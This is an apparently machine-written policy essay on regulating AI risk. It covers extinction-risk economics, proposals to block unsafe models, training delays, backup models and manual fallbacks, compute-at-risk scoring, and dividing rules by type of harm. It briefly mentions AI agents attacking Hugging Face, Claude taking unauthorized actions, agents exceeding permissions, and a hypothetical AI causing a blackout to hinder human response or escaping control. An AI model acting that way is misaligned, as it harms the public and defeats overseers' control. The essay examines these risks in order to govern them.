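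As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so at some point they should stop risking survival for more consumption. When they should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth the same as the last, and if γ is higher, each doubling is worth less than the last.

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
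|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Changing a fairly technical assumption about tastes therefore lowers the acceptable risk from one in three to one in fifty. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year would be 12% of consumption, and society shouldn't use AI at all.

Jones also shows that people should accept much more risk if AI helps them live longer, because both the risk and the benefit are then measured in lives. For example, if AI halved a death rate of 1% a year and people discounted the future by 1% a year, they would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%, even if they got no richer.

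These results assume that society can have the growth only by accepting the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers paying to make AI safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. The country gave up about 4% of its output in 2020 to fight Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of its people. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk, or about $300 billion for the United States, can be justified even if one gives no weight to future generations. The right amount depends on how much the money would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

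### The probability left over

No preventive rule reduces the risk to zero. The cheapest plan in Nagaraj and Lee's example still leaves about 1% of the irreversible transfers possible, which would mean about 50 a year with a million annual sessions. A limit can also be much looser than it looks. At that volume, a rule that allowed one irreversible event per 1,000 sessions would permit 1,000 a year. Some chance of extinction would remain too, so a government has to decide how much to tolerate and defend the figure.

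In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a numerical safety goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living near a plant. AI developers have been much vaguer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" and says that good choices can make them very small, but doesn't say how small.

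In Jones's first model, an annual risk is worth taking at the start only if the extra growth is more than six times as large. If AI added 3 percentage points to growth, the highest acceptable risk would be 0.5% a year. By this test, the cap of 1% a month that the AI Futures Project suggested for each company would be acceptable only if AI raised growth by about 70 percentage points. The test is probably still too generous, because the model leaves out the option of slower, safer progress that would deliver much of the same growth later.

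### Power to block a model

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) sets out what prevention might look like in law. Its rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of each company's risk report.

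The proposal also gives lawmakers several options for stopping unsafe models. A government agency could act if a developer hadn't completed the required reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little access. It could also act if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the problem was fixed and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, and bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

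Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares this to how American regulators oversee aircraft, but says stricter rules may be needed if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The size thresholds partly address that criticism by exempting small rivals, but they also exempt a small company that retrains a dangerous open model.

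The proposal has gaps even for large developers. It doesn't quantify "significant" risk, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A power to block releases wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. And restricting a model already in use works only if the developer runs it on its own servers.

By November, Amodei had gone further and called for rules that would block training as well as deployment when a model's capabilities outgrow its safeguards, as quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). But he doesn't want prevention to replace liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that AI companies should still pay for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed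 every rule. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

### A delayed training run

In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

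Earlier pauses came after something went wrong. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused some of its training while it added monitoring and strengthened its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the November delay, which makes it a better example of prevention. It is a small example, though, because six weeks is about a third of the time it takes for the length of tasks that agents can complete to double.

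A company acting alone can also abandon its commitments. Anthropic promised to stop training if its models' capabilities got too far ahead of its safety work, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Later that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed an open letter asking the government to help develop a way to slow frontier AI if necessary, which both companies endorsed, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

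If AI cures would save a million lives a year, delaying them by six weeks would lead to about 115,000 more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 70,000. Better security and alignment could plausibly lower it that much, but the benefit could disappear if a less careful rival used the six weeks to take the lead.

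## Buffers other than money, and rules divided by type of harm

A hospital's emergency generator keeps patients alive during power cuts, though it doesn't make the cuts any rarer. If AI had a similar buffer, society could tolerate some AI failures, as it tolerates some bank failures, without slowing development or building up an enormous fund.

Several writers have proposed buffers other than money. A useful test of whether a measure is really a buffer is whether it absorbs losses after a failure or makes the failure less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts measures in a similar way. Resistance measures reduce the likelihood or severity of a shock before it happens. Absorption measures keep essential services going during the shock, recovery measures restore normal life afterwards, and adaptation measures make society less vulnerable to the next one. Only absorption and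 recovery measures act as buffers in the way a bank's capital does.

### A second model in reserve

Mendonca and Baily suggest a substitute for the loss-absorbing capacity that large banks must have. AI providers that the financial system depends on would have to show that they have spare capacity, that they can switch to it quickly, and that customers could replace them in practice. Regulators would also limit how far a financial firm can rely on one AI provider, as they already limit how much a bank can lend to one customer.

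Suppose a bank loses $10 million each day its payments model is down, and a second model could do 80% of the work. A two-day outage would cost $20 million without the second model and $4 million with it. The second model is a buffer because it reduces the loss by $16 million after the first has failed.

A second model is a useful backup only if it fails independently of the first. If each is down one day in 100 and the outages are unrelated, both are down about one day in 10,000, or once in 27 years. If a shared data centre causes all the outages, the second model never helps. Independent substitutes may be hard to find, since three companies supply the models behind most AI deployments and TSMC, as Mendonca and Baily point out, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips.

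A second model can replace one that stops working, but it can't undo harm the first one has already done, such as leaking customers' records. Mendonca and Baily are concerned with the stability of the financial system, where they consider the risks from AI manageable. Their proposal suits that purpose but would do little against an engineered pandemic.

### People who can take over

Staff can also be a reserve. British financial firms must already decide how much disruption to each important service would be tolerable, and show that they could stay within that limit. Shelby (*The AI Resilience Gap*, 2026) proposes extending this to AI by rating each use on how critical it is and how easily the firm could do without it. Shelby argues that a fallback doesn't count as a control if the firm has documented it but not provided the resources to run it.

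Shelby gives the example of an AI assistant that answers customers' questions, with a staffed contact centre as backup. Suppose the firm would need 200 people to handle the calls without the assistant, but has cut the centre to 50. The written plan would look the same, but an outage would leave three-quarters of the calls unanswered. Workers' skills can also fade. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends tracking how well people work without AI, because a fallback is eroding if their output with AI rises while their performance without it weakens.

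A fallback is also useless if nobody knows it is needed. Shelby warns of "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time but its answers get steadily worse. Monitoring that checks only whether the service is running would miss this, so the firm has to decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going when AI is unavailable. Hospitals would need to be able to triage patients, banks to authorise payments, and utilities to maintain water supplies. Existing laws on emergency planning and on AI don't require these organisations to be able to deliver a service without AI.

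### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta's proposal follows Basel III more closely. It covers AI systems that developers use internally, which are often more capable and less regulated than released products. Three measures determine how strict the controls on each system must be.

The first, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

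Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, with 1 being the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. The second measure, cumulative red-team hours, counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to testers who are independent and have good access. The third, the alignment robustness score, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

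Mehta applies these to an imaginary research agent with about 400 users inside a leading developer. The developer trained it with 3 × 10^26 calculations. It has broad access to tools, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, because it can write to a system that feeds the company's products. The best estimate is therefore

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. The result is about 6.4 × 10^25. Because the strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, the incomplete disclosure puts the agent in that tier.

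| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

An agent in the strictest tier needs 1,000 weighted hours of testing, so this agent is 412 short. The government institute could make up the difference with 1,030 more hours at its present level of access, or with 412 if the developer gave it full access. The agent also needs a robustness score of 0.75 and has 0.62.

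The developer must therefore restrict the agent's network access and stop it writing to the product system until an independent audit. It also can't give the agent more users or tools, and must arrange more outside testing. These controls make an accident less likely or limit how far it could spread, but they don't absorb losses. A bank in trouble can use up part of its capital buffer, whereas a developer whose agent is misbehaving would want to tighten the agent's isolation, because relaxing it would make matters worse. Mehta's "buffers" may still be worth having, but they are preventive measures, and the name wrongly suggests a reserve.

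Mehta concedes several limits. AI capability has no balance sheet that an auditor could check, and no market continuously reprices a developer's risk. Capabilities change within weeks or months, so supervisors have less time for judgment than bank supervisors do. Developers could also improve their scores without becoming safer, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. To limit this in banking, the Basel rules set a floor on a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets at 72.5% of the standard calculation. For AI, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, along with outside audits.

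Another weakness of the scoring is that Mehta measures autonomy against the industry's most autonomous system. If a rival built an agent twice as autonomous, the research agent's range would halve without any change to the agent. Even the cautious estimate would drop to about 3.2 × 10^25, below the strictest tier. Older models' scores could therefore improve as the industry as a whole became more dangerous. Fixed reference points would avoid this, though developers might then build systems that fall just below them.

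Mehta also acknowledges the broader objection that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could seem more rigorous than they are and provide "false assurance". The thresholds in the example are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a score of 0.75 makes a model safe. Mehta replies that regulators should treat the measures as a first attempt and test them in exercises before relying on them.

### Stocks, slower release and safety margins

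| Measure | Does it bear a loss after failure? | Does it make failure less likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | Yes, if the first stops working | No |
| Manual fallback | Yes, if enough trained staff remain | No |
| Vaccine and food stocks | Yes, until they run out | Indirectly |
| Slower release | No, but the loss may be smaller | Yes |
| Margin below a dangerous capability | No | Yes |
| Isolation and access limits | No, but the loss may be smaller | Yes |

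Food and vaccine stocks are real buffers. Sixty days of food would get a city through a sixty-day breakdown in deliveries, whatever caused it. Vaccines are less flexible, since a stock made for one virus may do nothing against another.

Stockpiles can also help with prevention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that a government might have to shut down power or networks to stop an AI system that had escaped control. Officials would be more willing to order this if they knew that people had enough food, medicine and backup power to survive it. The stockpiles would then reduce the harm from a shutdown that might prevent something much worse.

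Every physical buffer has a limit. Chin and colleagues give the example of the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg ruptured five. Lifeboats were a second buffer, but the ship didn't carry enough to save all the passengers.

Slower release works differently, because it gives people time to prepare. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that attackers who got advanced AI hacking tools before defenders did could match or exceed the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya, two cyberattacks that cost billions of dollars. If defenders get the tools first, they can prevent such attacks by repairing the flaws that attackers would exploit.

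For gradual harms such as job losses, slower adoption can also reduce the damage. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) derives a condition under which some slower pace is better than adopting a technology all at once. In simplified terms, suppose instant adoption brings the equivalent of two extra years of the technology's full benefit, but adds adjustment costs of 3% of a year's output. The slower pace is better if the full benefit is worth less than 1.5% of output a year. If the benefit is larger, instant adoption is better despite the higher adjustment costs. This comparison makes sense only if society can eventually adjust.

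A safety margin looks more like capital, because it can absorb an error in measurement. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, and the developer stops at 80. If the test understates the model's ability by 15 points, the model is still below the dangerous level. But if the test understates it by 25 points, the model is already dangerous, and the margin doesn't pay for any harm the model causes. Margins also shrink quickly. If capability doubled every four months, like the length of tasks that agents can complete, a developer at half the dangerous level would use up its margin in four months unless it stopped.

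### Two sets of rules

Real buffers therefore exist, but they work only while people can still use them. This suggests dividing the rules by type of harm. Capital, insurance and liability would deal with bounded failures, and limits set in advance would deal with anything that could do unrecoverable harm. Gruetzemacher divides cases of lost control similarly. Governments need a plan for responding to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, and they have to prevent those where it would be impossible.

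In practice, the divided system might work like this:

1. Before using an AI system, the operator tells a regulator what the system can do and what it can reach.
2. The regulator works out the worst plausible result.
3. If the harm would be bounded, the operator proves that it could pay and goes ahead.
4. If the harm could be unrecoverable, the operator has to make the dangerous action impossible first.
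5. The operator remains liable for any harm in both cases.

Dividing rules by type of harm means society doesn't have to treat every chatbot as a possible catastrophe. Suppose a strict review costs $1 million, and only 10 of 10,000 AI systems could do unrecoverable harm. Reviewing only those 10 would cost $10 million, instead of $10 billion for all 10,000.

A pandemic that killed a million people doesn't fit neatly into either class. Society would recover, but no payment could make up for the harm, so such a pandemic belongs under the stricter rules.

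### Sorting a risk before it has shown its size

The saving depends on knowing which ten systems are dangerous. A bank that lends 100 can't lose more than 100 on the loan, but there is no such figure for the harm an AI system can do. Its worst failure may not have happened yet, and regulators who wait to see it will classify the system too late.

Regulators can look at the system's powers instead. Nagaraj and Lee suggest a register that ranks agents by how independently they act, whether their actions are reversible and how far those actions reach. They warn that an agent's usual behaviour can be misleading, since an attacker may activate permissions the agent has never used. Its rank should therefore depend on everything it could reach under attack. Shelby adds that an unimportant use can gradually become part of a critical service without anyone reclassifying it.

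The American power grid shows how sorting can go wrong even without AI. Its cybersecurity standards rank computer systems by the effect their failure could have. The vast majority of the grid's assets counted as "low-impact", according to Utility Dive, but a 2019 assessment found that a coordinated attack on several of them could affect an entire interconnected grid. Each asset's rating may have been reasonable by itself, but the ratings did not account for many assets failing together. The federal regulator, FERC, has since approved rules requiring low-impact systems to have password protections for remote users and to detect intrusions.

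### An agent with access to a power grid

AI could realistically help run the grid. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities already use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. An expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

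Suppose a utility wants an agent that can also open and close switches. It would restore power faster after storms, which is worth $200 million a year across all the utilities that would use it. But a flaw in the shared agent could black out much of the country for months and cost $2 trillion. The regulator doesn't know whether the annual chance of this is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

| Decision | If the chance is 1 in 1,000 | If the chance is 1 in 100,000 |
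|---|---|---|
| Treat as bounded and allow with insurance | Expected loss of $1.8 billion a year | Expected gain of $180 million a year |
| Treat as potentially unrecoverable and forbid switching | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |

If the regulator is too lenient, each utility might carry $1 billion of insurance and appear well protected. Each policy would cover a local blackout, but 40 of them would pay at most $40 billion towards a $2 trillion blackout. Money also couldn't quickly replace damaged transformers. The country would probably recover from the larger blackout alone, but it might not if an AI system had caused the blackout in order to stop people from responding to something else.

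If the regulator is too strict, the country gives up $180 million a year and some people spend longer without heating or medical equipment after storms. This mistake is harder to notice because nobody can identify the people a forbidden agent would have helped.

With these numbers, forbidding the agent is better if the regulator thinks there is more than a one in 11 chance that the higher risk is correct. If the possible loss were extinction, a far smaller chance would justify forbidding it. A regulator that followed this reasoning everywhere might put nearly every capable system under the strict rules, and the saving from having two classes would disappear.

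A better approach is to classify each of the agent's permissions separately. Forecasting demand and recommending repairs could fall under the insurance rules, while the regulator forbids the agent from switching power across a wide area. For the intermediate permission to disconnect customers, hardware could limit each copy to 2% of its utility's customers. Even if every copy misbehaved at once, about 2% of customers would lose power, provided the disturbance didn't cause other equipment to fail. *The Law of Stop* would also require physical equipment to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password or training.

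The regulator would have to recheck the classification whenever the agent gained a new permission or more utilities adopted it. But the classification replaces an unanswerable question about the worst thing an agent might ever do with several that engineers can partly answer.

### Shared causes and false comfort

One objection to dividing the rules is that small and large harms often have the same causes. Chin and colleagues describe a truck driver who skids on a wet road and may either recover and finish the journey or have a fatal crash. An agent that exceeds its permissions might likewise delete one file or disable a power station, depending on where it is running.

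If one agency handled insurance claims and another handled catastrophic risk, the first might pay a claim for a deleted file and close the case without telling the second. Dividing harms by type makes sense for deciding how to respond to them, but it is a poor guide to their causes, so the two agencies would have to share incident reports and investigate causes together.

Another objection is that paying for small harms may make people less worried about large ones. A developer that had settled every claim promptly for ten years would look responsible, and legislators might see less need to restrict it. Regulators might also spend most of their time on the claims that arrive every week and neglect a catastrophe that has never happened. There isn't yet direct evidence that either of these happens with AI, and regular claims could instead keep reminding people that the systems fail.

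A strict division could also discourage governments from preparing for the worst cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls incident response and resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats prevention and resilience as complementary, and distinguishes recovering by a given date from avoiding a permanent end. It also warns that recovery from a local incident is weak evidence about a civilisation-scale disaster. For example, a city recovers from a blackout partly because other cities send repair crews.

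The two kinds of protection multiply:

chance of permanent disaster = chance of catastrophe × chance that society never recovers from it

If the chance of catastrophe is 1% and society would fail to recover in one case out of five, the chance of permanent disaster is 0.2%. Halving the first number through prevention and the second through measures such as food stocks and backup communications would cut it to 0.05%. Stocks can help only if recovery is possible. But if they made governments confident enough to relax their limits, and the chance of catastrophe doubled to 2%, the chance of permanent disaster would be back at 0.2%.
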